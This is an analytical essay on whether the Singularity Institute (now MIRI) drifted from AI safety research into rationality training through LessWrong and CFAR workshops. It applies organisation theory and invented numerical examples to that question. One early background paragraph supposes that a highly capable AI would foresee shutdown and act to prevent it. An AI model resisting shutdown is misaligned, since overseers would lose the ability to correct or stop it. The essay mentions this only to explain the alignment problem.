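# Mission creep in AI safety organisations: from technical research to rationality training

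## The Singularity Institute, its rationality work and how to tell drift from strategy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than people. It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until January 2013. In the years before the name change, it put much of its effort into teaching people to reason better, first through a blog and then through residential courses. From outside, this looks like a different line of work. In 2012 it moved the teaching into a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). People who followed the institute disagreed about whether it had drifted from its purpose or had chosen a deliberate, indirect way of pursuing it.

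A computer system that can plan will pursue whatever goal its design or training produced, which may differ from the one its makers intended. If the system is weak, people can notice the difference and switch it off. A system much better than people at planning and persuasion might foresee this and would have reason to prevent it, since almost any goal is harder to reach after a shutdown. Its makers would therefore need to get its goals right before it became that capable, and nobody yet has a reliable way to do this. Researchers call this the alignment problem. The institute's early name for a solution was Friendly AI, meaning a highly capable AI whose goals are safe for humanity. Estimates of the danger vary widely, but MIRI now regards human extinction as the default outcome and wants AI development to stop until someone has solved the problem.

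Eliezer Yudkowsky, then twenty, founded the institute in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Sources differ on its original purpose. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* reports that the institute's tax forms up to 2006 gave its main purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". MIRI's own history page says the founding goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and that Yudkowsky realised alignment would be a problem sometime between 2000 and 2003. The two accounts are compatible if the founders first expected a very intelligent machine to turn out moral more or less by itself. The mission had therefore already changed once by about 2003, when it was research towards an AI with safe goals, and that aim is the sensible baseline for judging later drift.

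In April 2003 Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the institute needed bright programmers, and mentioned a planned book on rationality that would attract talent. From 2006 he wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI, and in 2009 he started LessWrong, a community blog on the same subjects. The 2003 message is evidence that he had the idea of recruiting through rationality well before the rationality work grew large, but not that anyone planned the scale it later reached.

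The disagreement was public by the time the institute was renamed. *The Singularity Wars*, a 2013 LessWrong post by someone who had followed the institute since 2005, called the rationality work "highly successful" as a tactic for bringing in researchers and organisers but "a distraction" as a strategy against AI risk, and congratulated the institute on splitting off CFAR. A commenter replied that the focus had been "quite purposeful": the institute was not finding enough people who could think sensibly about the future, so Yudkowsky gathered a community of them, and then the institute went back to pushing on AI. The poster partly conceded, admitting to having assumed that other recruits would stumble on the institute's website, as the poster had. The two agreed on most of the facts, including that effort had moved and good people had come, but they had no shared test for whether this was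 drift or strategy.

### What the training consists of

Rationality training, as CFAR practises it, teaches general habits of forming accurate beliefs and acting on goals, which people can then apply to any subject. It usually takes place at retreats. CFAR ran about sixty of these between 2012 and 2020, most about four days long, and charged $3,900 for a workshop. In the current version, about 25 participants and five instructors spend four and a half days together, taking classes, doing paired exercises and talking over meals. The classic classes, none of which is about AI, include Inner Simulator (picturing a plan vividly enough to find out whether one really expects it to work), Resolve Cycles and Goal Factoring.

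Goal factoring is a fair example of the style. The participant picks something they do often or that takes time, money or effort, lists every goal it serves, and looks for another way to achieve them all. LessWrong's *Goal Factoring* gives the example of someone who goes to the gym for exercise and browses Facebook for company, and who could replace both by playing tennis with a friend.

The chapter on *Goal Factoring* in CFAR's handbook gives a longer example. Valentine Smith, a co-founder of CFAR, was teaching university students while developing rationality seminars and commuting between two cities, and he resented the hours he spent grading. He listed the purposes of grading, which were to give students feedback, measure his teaching, motivate the class, and signal that he cared and was competent. Then he ran what CFAR calls a button test, asking himself whether he would press a magic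 button that delivered all of those benefits without his ever grading another paper. He noticed some hesitation, took it as a sign that the list was incomplete, and added to it until the hesitation went away.

Next he brainstormed replacements without asking whether they were sane, such as paying a grader, handing out marks at random, or making the course so hard that half the class quit. Working through these, he noticed that he and his students also waited too long to learn whether they were on track. In the system he settled on, students worked on a problem in black pen for about ten minutes, corrected their own work in red against a solution on the board, and switched back to black for the next problem. After a few rounds of fixes, the system met every goal on his list with much less effort. The procedure ends with a reality check, in which participants imagine living with the new plan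 and look for goals it leaves out or parts they would dread.

The handbook rates the evidence for the technique as "Anecdotally strong" and does not derive it from any particular body of psychological research. Even if the technique improves how people mark exams, it could contribute to AI safety only through what the people who learn such techniques go on to do.

### A short chronology

The dates up to 2020 come mostly from the MIRI timeline and Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, and the later ones come from the two organisations themselves.

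| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute (27 July) |
| 2009 | Yudkowsky starts LessWrong (February) |
| 2011 | First training camps: a one-week "minicamp" from 28 May, then a Rationality Boot Camp from mid-June into August |
| 2012 | The institute announces CFAR under that name (May) and sells its annual conference, the Singularity Summit (December) |
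| 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI (30 January) |
| 2016 | CFAR announces a focus on AI safety, to the regret of some who had valued it as cause-neutral, that is, not committed in advance to any one problem (December) |
| 2020 | CFAR suspends its workshops during the COVID-19 pandemic |
| 2024 | MIRI expands its communications team, a year after shifting much of its focus to the general public |
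| 2025 | CFAR returns to full workshops (November) |

CFAR ran an experimental mini-workshop in June 2025, according to its list of updates. CFAR's *November 2025 Workshop Pilot Program* describes the November event as the organisation's first "mainline" workshop since 2022. A second followed near Austin, Texas, in January 2026. CFAR (2026) then announced another for 30 September to 4 October, with Inner Simulator and Goal Factoring still on the programme.

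The table omits one date that bears on the dispute, 18 July 2011, when CFAR's founders drew up its articles of incorporation under the provisional name Feynman Foundation. The first minicamp had ended about six weeks earlier, and the Boot Camp was still running. Incorporating a separate charity is a deliberate step, so by the summer of 2011 at least some of those involved saw the training as a distinct enterprise. The paperwork does not show whether they wanted to protect the research from the training or to give the training room to grow.

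### Mission creep and related terms

"Mission creep" began as military slang. On 12 February 1993, the journalist Christopher Burns filed a story from Somalia, where American troops had gone to deliver aid to a starving population. Burns wrote that their role had "unofficially widened" to rebuilding houses, digging wells and creating police forces, and officials called this "mission creep". According to The Week's *5 signs your 'limited' Iraq intervention is spiraling out of control*, this was the phrase's first appearance in the English-language press.

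The mission kept widening. In June militiamen under the warlord Mohamed Farah Aideed killed 24 Pakistani peacekeepers, and by late August the United States had sent a special operations force to capture him. According to the official history by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Hoar, the regional commander, warned in September of a "potential for additional mission creep". By the same account, from May a committee of deputies in Washington steered the policy through "a series of incremental adjustments", some so subtle that people at lower levels did not recognise them as major changes.

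Robert Gosende, who headed the US Liaison Office in Mogadishu, disputed Hoar's view that American objectives had diverged from those of the United Nations. He pointed out that officials in Washington had coordinated "every phrase, period and comma" of the UN resolution in question. The case that made the phrase "mission creep" famous thus involved the same disagreement as the Singularity Institute's, over whether a change was drift or a policy everyone had agreed to.

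A year later the Los Angeles Times' *Haiti Clashes Raise ‘Mission Creep’ Fear* (1994) described the term as an "unconscious expansion" of a force's basic role. Applied to organisations, *mission creep* is the gradual expansion of activities beyond the original purpose without a clear decision to change it. A *pivot* is an announced and reasoned change of mission, and MIRI describes its own turn to alignment in the early 2000s as one. *Goal displacement* is narrower than creep. It occurs when an organisation starts to pursue a means to a goal as a goal in itself, as when a charity treats fundraising as its achievement. In *goal succession* an organisation takes up a new goal after reaching or abandoning the old one.

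Adam Siegel's 1998 study of the military cases, summarised by The Week, distinguishes four kinds of change. "Task accretion" occurs when a force takes on extra tasks that its original objective requires, and "mission shift" when the extra tasks expand the mission. "Mission transition" is an unclear or unstated move to new objectives, and "mission leap" is an explicit choice of new objectives. Task accretion is the useful category here. If the institute could not staff a research programme without first teaching people to think about the subject, then the teaching was a task its original objective required and should not be called "creep".

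The word also carries a judgement. The diplomat Richard Holbrooke recalled that in debates inside the Clinton administration, nobody ever clearly defined mission creep, and people invoked it only to kill someone else's proposal. In *Anchors Aweigh*, Grimes, Williams and Zhao define mission drift as a discontinuity that audiences perceive between an organisation's actions and its image. By that definition, the Singularity Institute drifted once enough onlookers perceived such a discontinuity, whatever its staff intended. The definition is reasonable for studying reputations, but it cannot settle whether the research suffered.

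### Four questions

Four questions break the dispute into parts that evidence can reach.

Mission statements and tax forms show whether an organisation's stated aim changed, but they can mislead, because a loosely worded statement can stay the same while the work changes. The Week complains that even the supposedly limited aims of the 2014 airstrikes in Iraq were "broad enough to justify practically anything", and the Singularity Institute's 2010 statement ended with a catch-all about humanity surviving future technology. A new statement that precedes the new activity suggests a deliberate decision, while one that follows years later more likely records a change that had already happened.

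Staff time, spending and published output all help show whether the share of effort given to each activity changed. Outsiders notice such a change first, and most accusations of drift rest on it.

*Did the organisation judge the new activity by its results for the original aim?* For rationality training, the relevant result would be how many people went on to do or support AI safety research, not how satisfied participants were. Rice and Naik quote one funder applying this standard: the Open Philanthropy Project understood a 2015 summer programme that CFAR ran for MIRI to have been relatively successful at recruiting MIRI staff. The standard is difficult to apply because research on machines that do not yet exist gives very slow feedback on whether it is succeeding. A workshop shows whether participants are happy as soon as it ends, and it is tempting to steer by that instead. CFAR's button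 test is useful here. If pressing a button would deliver the researchers without the workshops, would the organisation press it? Hesitation would point to an unstated second aim or to goal displacement.

*Did the new activity use resources that the original work would otherwise have had?* Judging whether resources were diverted requires a guess about what would have happened without the new activity. Fees from participants who would never have donated to AI research don't reduce its funding, but a year that a researcher spends on the new activity is lost to research.

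An invented case shows why a yes to the second question proves little by itself. A laboratory sets out to find a vaccine for a cattle disease. Nine of its ten staff do research and one teaches statistics, because applicants keep arriving unable to analyse a trial. Five years later it has 25 staff, of whom nine do research and sixteen teach. The share of staff doing research has fallen from 90 per cent to 36 per cent, although the laboratory's statutes have not changed.

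Suppose first that tuition fees pay all sixteen teachers, that the director keeps a list of former students who have joined the vaccine work, and that she has said she will close the course if the list stops growing. The laboratory has lost no research and may have gained some. Now suppose instead that the director reports enrolments and student ratings to her board, cannot name a student who came to work on the vaccine, and has left four new bench posts unfilled to pay for a lecture hall. In this second case the laboratory has drifted, although the headcounts, and therefore the 36 per cent, are the same as in the first.

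Mixed answers are possible too. A director might leave the four posts unfilled on purpose because she expects the course to supply better researchers within three years, and she might count them as they arrive. She would then be diverting resources as part of a strategy. If too few researchers arrived to make up for the unfilled posts, she would have made a serious mistake, but her laboratory would not have drifted.

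## What organisation theory says about why goals shift

Sociologists and economists have described several ways in which sensible behaviour inside an organisation can shift its effort away from its purpose, even if nobody wants that to happen. They developed most of these ideas by studying political parties, government offices and firms, so each needs some adapting before it applies to a small research charity like the Singularity Institute.

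### Survival, rules and allies

Michels (1966), in *Oligarchy*, an extract from his 1911 book *Political Parties*, tried to explain why socialist parties that preached equality had ended up under small groups of permanent leaders. He concluded, "Who says organization, says oligarchy." He reasoned that ten thousand members cannot meet whenever a decision is due, so they send delegates. The delegates' work grows complicated and calls for skills that most members lack, and eventually the party pays people to do it full time. In the early days of German socialism, the local representative kept his ordinary job and took little or no money for party work. By Michels's time, a professional had usually replaced him, and members could no longer follow the work closely enough to control it.

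That claim is about power and does not by itself explain why goals shift. Michels gave part of the explanation when he observed that socialists saw organisation as the only means to socialism, and so came to think of the party as containing the revolution within itself. People who believe this have a reason to put the party's safety ahead of any risky attempt to achieve socialism. According to the encyclopedia entry *Oligarchy, Iron Law of*, the German Social Democratic Party did become "an end in itself" for its small elite.

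Michels also looked at a school that the German socialists ran in Berlin from 1906 for people who wanted posts in the party or the unions. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 found jobs in it as soon as the course ended, and 40 went back to manual labour. So about 55 per cent of the 89 newcomers got jobs in the movement. Michels thought the school was creating a caste of would-be commanders. But the school was meant to prepare people for these jobs, so a party treasurer could have taken the same figures as proof that it was working.

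Much of this does not apply to the Singularity Institute, which had no mass membership for its leaders to escape, but the belief that the organisation is indispensable might. If staff think hardly anyone else is working on the danger from AI, they have a respectable reason to take on whatever work keeps the institute running, and an outsider will struggle to tell that reason from the staff's wish to keep their jobs.

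Merton (1957), in a reprint of his 1940 essay on bureaucracy, described a slower process, in which officials come to value rules for their own sake. An office needs its staff to behave reliably, so it trains them to follow rules strictly. To be safe, it instils more devotion to the rules than the work requires, much as an engineer designs a bridge to bear more than the expected load. In a case the rules' drafters did not foresee, the habits that usually make the office efficient then make it fail.

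His example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. In 1927 Balchen declared his intention to become an American citizen, which required five years of continuous residence. The naturalisation bureau decided that the expedition had interrupted his residence. Although it was an American expedition and he had sailed under the American flag, the bureau would not assume that the expedition's Antarctic base was on American soil.

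Merton attributed much of this to career incentives, since promotion by seniority and pensions reward people who follow procedure. But he suspected that pride of craft mattered more than self-interest. Officials identify with their way of working and resist changes that others impose on it. He saw the same pride in pickpockets, who take extra risks for the prestige of emptying a left front trouser pocket. He had made the general point two years before the bureaucracy essay, in *Social Structure and Anomie* (1938), which describes groups in which "activities originally conceived as instrumental are transmuted into ends in themselves".

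Merton describes rigid officials, however, and mission creep involves change, so his account poorly explains why a research institute would start teaching. It better explains why the teaching might continue after the reason for it had lapsed. By then some of the staff would be good at teaching and proud of the courses they had built.

Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) located the cause of shifting goals outside the organisation. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and promoted development in a poor farming region, needed local consent. It won this by handing much of its agricultural programme to established farm interests, including the state agricultural colleges. Selznick called this co-optation, meaning that leaders bring outsiders into their decisions to avert a threat. The agency's official aims did not change, but the outsiders gained real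 influence. They steered the programme towards the better-off farmers they already served and helped to undo the agency's early policy of keeping a strip of land around its reservoirs publicly owned.

For the Singularity Institute, the corresponding outsiders would be blog readers, volunteers and advisers who cared more about rationality than about AI. The institute needed their goodwill, and they could have shifted its work without anyone rewriting the mission statement.

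### Income

Resource dependence theory makes a similar argument about money. Its central text is *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), by Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik. The Stanford Graduate School of Business page on the book quotes their claim that an organisation's dependence on its surroundings makes outside control "both possible and almost inevitable". An organisation needs money and other resources to survive, and other people hold them. Managers therefore attend most to whoever supplies the most, and over time they do more of what those suppliers want. Suppliers can influence managers without giving orders. For example, a grant officer who asks keen questions about one programme and none about another shows managers which one interests the funder.

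In *More than a Metaphor*, Wry, Cobb and Aldrich (2013) judged resource dependence theory arguably the most comprehensive of its generation of theories about organisations and their environments. But almost every charity depends on somebody, so dependence alone cannot explain why only some drift. A useful explanation also has to specify who funded the charity and what they wanted in return.

The type of income matters too. Froelich (1999), in *Diversification of Revenue Strategies*, compared the effects of private gifts, government funding and commercial activity on nonprofits, including goal displacement. The comparison is relevant because rationality training could bring in both gifts and fees. A donor to the institute may want research and accept training as a route to it, whereas a customer is paying for the workshop itself. If fees cover the cost, the theory suggests that courses will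 be made to suit customers, whether or not those customers are interested in AI.

Tremblay Boire (2014) applied resource dependence theory to the influence of institutional funders on nonprofits. She also distinguished two things that might replace a formal goal: routines, as in Merton, and a goal that is easier to reach. The easier goal looks like the greater risk for the Singularity Institute, because nobody could say in 2011 when, or whether, anyone would know how to build a Friendly AI, while the organisers of a week-long camp can be fairly sure of completing it.

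Still, moving toward activities that bring in money can be harmless or even useful. Fees might pay for an activity that supports the research, or free an institute from a donor who wants something worse. The theory explains why organisations move this way, but one has to look at the results to see whether the move did damage.

### Why visible work attracts effort

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking in favour of the basic skills that standardised tests cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the critics could be right even if every teacher was conscientious and the tests were accurate.

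In their model an employer wants a worker to divide effort between two tasks but can observe only the first. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a commission, α₁, on each unit of measured performance. The worker does more of the first task until the extra pay no longer covers the extra strain. If the employer wants some of both tasks, the best commission is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

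B₁ and B₂ are the employer's gains from a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how fast each task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ measures the extent to which effort on one task makes the other more tiring. The denominator accounts for risk through r, the worker's dislike of an uncertain income, and σ², the noise in the measurement.

The top line accounts for the effort that the commission draws away from the invisible task. For every unit of effort the commission adds to the visible task, the worker withdraws C₁₂/C₂₂ units from the invisible one, each worth B₂ to the employer. If the tasks compete for the same energy, C₁₂ is positive and the commission should be smaller. The employer may even do best to penalise the visible task despite valuing it. If doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and a larger commission helps both.

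Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that in one special case the best commission is zero. A homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time but cannot measure care or helpful advice, and the job is worthless without them. The homeowner should then pay a flat fee with no bonus for speed. The proof assumes that people will do some work without a bonus, which fits a charity.

They also cited Anderson and Schmittlein's research on electronics firms, which found that the difficulty of measuring individual sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff instead of using independent agents on commission. That finding fits the model, but it doesn't test how charities choose between research and teaching.

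The employer in the model works out the best contract in advance, knowing what it cannot see, whereas donors, colleagues and blog readers mostly respond to what they notice. Their praise and money then act like a commission, even though nobody designed it.

#### An invented example

Suppose that an institute has 100 staff hours a week. It spends x hours on research and y on training, so x + y = 100. Suppose too that the mission gains

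3 ln(1 + x) + ln(1 + y).

The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly, so the first hours of either activity do more good than later ones. The factor of 3 gives research three times the weight of training.

One more hour of research adds about 3/(1 + x) to the mission, and one more hour of training adds about 1/(1 + y). While these differ, moving an hour from one activity to the other brings an improvement, so the best split makes them equal:

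3/(1 + x) = 1/(1 + y)

1 + x = 3(1 + y)

101 − y = 3 + 3y, since x = 100 − y

y = 98/4 = 24.5

The mission does best with 75.5 hours of research and 24.5 of training.

Now suppose that donors and staff notice 20 per cent of the value of research and 90 per cent of the value of training. Research is slow and hard to judge, whereas anyone can see a full classroom. Money, praise and job satisfaction follow what people notice, which is

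0.2 × 3 ln(1 + x) + 0.9 ln(1 + y) = 0.6 ln(1 + x) + 0.9 ln(1 + y).

The same steps give the split with the greatest rewards:

0.6/(1 + x) = 0.9/(1 + y)

0.6(1 + y) = 0.9(101 − y)

1.5y = 90.3

y = 60.2

Training has gone from about a quarter of the week to three-fifths, although nobody has changed their mind about the mission.

| Hours of research | Hours of training | Value to the mission | Value that people notice |
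|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 13.85 | 2.77 |
| 75.5 | 24.5 | 16.25 | 5.52 |
| 39.8 | 60.2 | 15.24 | 5.93 |

As the institute moves from the second row to the third, its supporters see improvement while its progress on the mission falls. With the right split, it could have achieved 15.24 in about 77 hours, so it is in effect wasting 23 hours a week. Even with too much training, the institute does better than one that does none, although this ranking depends on the formula, which makes the first few hours of training very valuable.

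The pull towards training comes from the gap between the two percentages. If supporters also noticed only 20 per cent of the value of training, the most rewarding split would again be 24.5 hours. Donors who cannot learn to judge research could therefore do some good by giving less weight to workshop numbers, for the same reason that the homeowner pays a flat fee.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also argued that when an employer wants different amounts of effort from two workers, it should give one all the tasks that are hardest to monitor and the other all the easiest. It can then reward the second worker strongly without drawing effort away from the tasks that are hard to monitor. This is a reasonable argument for moving training into a separate organisation, as the Singularity Institute did in 2012, though it is not evidence that anyone there had this reason in mind. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledged,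 however, that some tasks cannot be separated. A worker paid by the piece, for example, can always work faster by taking less care. A workshop instructor can likewise please the participants without producing anyone who goes on to work on AI safety, and creating a new legal entity does not solve that problem, as CFAR's weak feedback loops later showed.

### Drift as something audiences perceive

These mechanisms all concern what happens to the work, whereas *Anchors Aweigh*, by Grimes, Williams and Zhao, focuses more on when outsiders conclude that an organisation has drifted. People in and around an organisation want different things from it, and what they want changes. These varied and changing demands push the organisation into actions that don't match its earlier pattern. Leaders who pay close attention coordinate the change, but otherwise members respond separately and small departures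 can add up. The paper cites a study of a church in which one minor decision amplified another until the church had moved far from its old ways.

How deeply an organisation changes depends partly on how much spare money its leaders have, and the proposed relation is U-shaped. Poor organisations change their core work because funders press them to, while rich ones change it because they can afford pet projects, as when America Online used its soaring share price to buy Time Warner for $165 billion. Organisations with about as much money as they need are more likely to keep their core work and change only peripheral activities. So a charity could drift after a windfall as well as after a lean year, which simpler versions of resource dependence theory would not account for.

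Audiences then judge separately whether the organisation is still authentic and whether it is responding to the world. A coordinated change looks deliberate, and people forgive it more easily. Google expanded into robotics and biotechnology with few complaints that it had betrayed its mission of organising information. General Motors let its brands' price ranges overlap, with some Chevrolets costing more than Cadillacs, and buyers found the brands less believable. A change to the core business also looks more responsive than small adjustments do.

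If this is right, accusations of drift depend partly on communication. An institute that explained its rationality work early and often would hear fewer complaints than one that did the same work and said little about it. But the paper illustrates its propositions with companies that its three writers selected, and it reports no test of whether audiences generally behave this way.

Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020), in *Anchors Aweigh? Then Time to Head Upstream*, welcomed the attempt but thought the model was relevant to only some organisations. They also argued that researchers need a theory of "mission" before they can have one of "drift". The second objection is a strong one in the case of the Singularity Institute, because a summer camp is drift if the institute's mission is to write the mathematics of a safe AI, but may not be if the mission is to get humanity safely through the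 arrival of AI. In *Beyond hybridity*, Grimes and his co-authors defended applying the idea to all organisations because conflicting values affect all of them.

### The case for broadening

Grimes (2019) took the opposing view in the financial magazine Barron's. He said that when investors hear "mission creep", they assume a new direction will damage or distract the organisation, an assumption he called "lazy and often false". Blockbuster, the video rental chain, illustrates his point because it kept its business model for too long. Netflix started in 1997, and by 1999 Blockbuster had begun to notice that people were changing how they got films. It made small adjustments and tried to buy its main rival in the old business, but it did not offer online DVD rental until 2004.

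This argument is stronger for changing methods than for changing aims. A company that abandons video shops and makes money elsewhere has succeeded by its investors' standards, but a charity that abandons AI safety and thrives as a school has succeeded only as a school. Donors who gave for AI safety are entitled to ask what happened to that work. For them, broadening is sound if the new work serves the original aim better than more of the old work would have, or if they now agree that the aim should change.

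It can easily pass that test. Early on, a research institute may have money for a second researcher but nobody suitable to hire. Another hour spent looking for such people could then be worth more than another hour of research. In the invented example, too, research alone scored worst. The institute's defenders made this type of claim when they said that it lacked people who could think sensibly about the future. Whether they were right depends on the supply of researchers, which no general theory of organisations can establish.

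### What the records would show

A theory of this sort describes tendencies, so it cannot establish what happened in one case. As with the vaccine laboratory, the division of effort alone does not show whether an organisation has strayed from its mission. If training had a weight of 4.5 in the mission instead of 1, the 60.2 hours in the invented example would be exactly right. The theory also cannot show how much research the Singularity Institute would have done if it had never taught anybody.

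Organisation theory offers so many mechanisms for goal change that a critic can find one to fit almost any organisation's history, including a history of good decisions. A mechanism is worth using only if some pattern in the organisation's records would count against it.

| Explanation | What the records would show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of the organisation | New work appears when the old goal stalls or funding is at risk; plans treat growth as an achievement | Leaders close or give away a programme that is growing |
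| Means becoming ends | Courses continue after their stated reason has lapsed; reports count sessions held | Staff drop popular courses that do nothing for the original aim |
| Influence of allies | Work shifts after new advisers, partners or volunteers gain a say, while the official aim stays the same | The shift comes first, and the allies arrive because of it |
| Dependence on income | Money for training arrives or grows before the training does | Leaders start the training with general funds and keep it going at a loss |
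| Visibility of the work | Reports give figures for training and little for research; effort follows the figures | Effort moves towards research that supporters cannot easily judge |
| Perceived drift | Complaints rise after unexplained changes and fall after an explanation, with spending much the same | Complaints follow the actual division of effort, however well the leaders explain it |
| Sound adaptation | A written reason precedes the change; staff count results for the original aim and act on the count | The reason appears only afterwards, or nobody counts |

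Dates are useful evidence because they are hard to fake. Minutes or a budget can show whether the money or the plan came first. A written strategy is weaker evidence than it looks, since people whose goals have drifted can also write one. The Singularity Institute gave CFAR its independence, and giving away a growing programme seems to be evidence against the survival explanation. But the separation also left two organisations with paid staff where there had been one, so this evidence is ambiguous.

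The most telling evidence would come from a situation where the explanations predicted different behaviour, such as when workshops were full and paid for themselves but led hardly anyone into AI safety research. Staff motivated by income or applause would run more of them, while staff using them to find researchers would change them or stop.

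## The institute's argument for teaching rationality

The Singularity Institute had reasons for teaching rationality on record years before its first training camp in 2011. No single document sets out the whole case, but Yudkowsky's messages and blog posts supply most of it and his colleagues later supplied the rest. Put together, it has five premises:

1. Too few people think clearly about the risk from AI.
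2. The cause is general faults in reasoning, and nothing peculiar to AI.
3. Training can correct those faults.
4. People who have had the training will turn to AI risk.
5. All this does more for AI safety than the same effort spent on research.

### From a book to a school

In *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, a fundraising message from late 2002, Yudkowsky listed some "attainable first steps" on which he had made progress. They included working out as much Friendly AI theory as possible in advance and building a movement around the Singularity, the expected arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence. So he was gathering supporters early on, though not yet by teaching them to reason.

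The following April, he began planning the book that he hoped would attract programmers. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes him as saying its subject would be "the underlying theory and specific human practice of rationality". A book could appeal to the sort of person the institute wanted to hire without improving anyone's thinking, so the 2003 plan did not depend on any claim about what was wrong with people's reasoning or whether training could fix it.

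By 2009 Yudkowsky intended to produce clear thinkers as well as attract them. In *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, a LessWrong post from that March, he wrote that after years of getting bogged down he had "explicitly recursed on the job of creating rationalists". Programmers use "recurse" to mean setting a task aside to solve a smaller one that it depends on.

In 2011 he explained why. He said he had spent several years trying to get other people involved and had failed because they lacked the background to follow the advanced arguments. He argued that a plan to save the world through AI research would always lose out to a charity for kittens with rare diseases unless the audience knew about scope insensitivity (people's concern barely rises with the number of lives at stake) and the affect heuristic (people judge a risk by how it makes them feel). Since he had begun explaining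 these basics, he said, the institute had grown faster and drawn more interesting people.

Anna Salamon, who had worked at the institute since 2008 and later co-founded CFAR, took up the problem in the same year. According to an account quoted in the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, she volunteered to work out how to overcome people's tendency to dismiss AI risk. But a course in reasoning would help only people who dismiss an idea without thinking it through, not those who have thought it through and found the argument poor.

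### Why people dismissed the risk

There was certainly a shortage of people working on the problem. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director since the previous November, named only two organisations that worked directly on AI risk, his own and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and both were small. It is much harder to say whether people outside them thought clearly about the subject, because anyone convinced of a danger will be tempted to treat agreement as a sign of clear thinking.

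Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, accused the institute of roughly this in a long critique published in May 2012. A LessWrong user reposted part of it as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique*. Karnofsky thought that when people rejected the institute's arguments, it often blamed their inferior rationality when it should have sharpened or re-examined the arguments.

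Karnofsky himself was an awkward case for the institute's theory. He had read most of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of posts on reasoning, and said that he disagreed with very little in them and would not have disagreed with much even before reading them. He still found the institute's case about AI unconvincing, so a person can evidently accept the general principles and reject what the institute drew from them. This is only one case, and the verdict did not last, at least in terms of funding. Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky also co-founded, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million in 2017, according to a fuller edition of the MIRI timeline. But better arguments or progress in AI would explain those grants at least as well as any improvement in the funder's reasoning.

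Yudkowsky argued most fully that the faults are general in *Raising the Sanity Waterline*, another LessWrong post from March 2009. His example was religion, which he regarded as a plain error. He compared it to a dead canary in a coal mine, because throwing out the canary does not clear the gas. The gas stood for people's ignorance of basics such as what counts as evidence and how to tell a real answer from one that merely stops the questions. He thought a four-credit undergraduate course could introduce nearly all of these basics, yet some Nobel laureates, including Richard Smalley and Robert Aumann, held religious beliefs that in his view nobody who had absorbed the course could hold. On this argument, a gifted programmer can't rely on intelligence and scientific experience to prevent errors about AI, since they don't prevent even so large an error as religion.

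Salamon later applied the point to AI researchers. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Anna Salamon*, reproduces her summary of a project to teach them "specialized rationality skills". The summary starts from the finding that even people with very high IQs are subject to many biases. The recommended grant for the project was $111,757.

Even for a reader who shares Yudkowsky's view of religion, the example of the Nobel laureates both supports and weakens the argument for teaching rationality. Aumann is known for a theorem about how rational people should respond to one another's opinions, so he had a technical understanding of evidence. If he was wrong about religion, he did not apply what he knew in one domain to another. Students of a general reasoning course could fail in the same way, and the course is valuable for AI safety only if they apply it to a subject it may not mention.

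Another, simpler explanation for AI researchers' indifference was that the institute had not shown them much. *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?*, a question posted on LessWrong in 2011, cited a talk in which Yudkowsky said that most of what one needs for Friendly AI is a rigorous understanding of AI in general. The post argued that specialists in AI and machine learning should therefore be able to recognise good work by the institute, and that they did not because its publications were mostly high-level arguments. Muehlhauser granted in 2012 that the institute's arguments were often vague, and said that writing out hundreds of them precisely would take a lot of money and time.

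Both explanations could be partly right, but they imply different remedies. An institute with vague arguments should write better papers before it tries to improve its readers' reasoning. Later events fit the simpler explanation slightly better. In 2013 MIRI announced that it would cut back on outreach and concentrate on mathematics. According to the MIRI timeline, the number of Google Scholar results mentioning it by name rose from 29 that year to 128 in 2017. Interest in AI was growing everywhere in those years, so the institute's change of course can explain only part of the increase.

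### Whether training could help

Karnofsky objected to the teaching itself because he had seen no compelling evidence that the institute's staff or supporters were unusually rational or knew anything special about rationality. He enjoyed the Sequences, which people had pointed him to, but did not think they demonstrated the skill they described, just as pleasant and sensible essays about basketball would not show that their author could play.

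Karnofsky said that successful companies, prestigious awards, clear innovations, or wealth and power would change his mind. Yudkowsky had set a similar standard when he warned readers against defining the rationalist as anyone other than the person "smiling from on top of a giant heap of utility", meaning the person who gets what they want. Karnofsky thought that, by that standard, the institute's people were not impressive enough to be training others. He also expected unfounded confidence to do practical harm by making the institute too selective about whom it hired and whose criticism it took seriously, and too trusting of its own untested theories.

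Muehlhauser replied that Karnofsky was using the word "rationality" differently from cognitive scientists, who use it to mean roughly the ability to choose well given one's evidence and goals. Someone may have plenty of this ability without being rich, either because they started with little or because they want something other than money. This is a fair point about individuals, but it is less help to an organisation that had pursued a stated goal for twelve years and was asking donors to judge how well it had done so.

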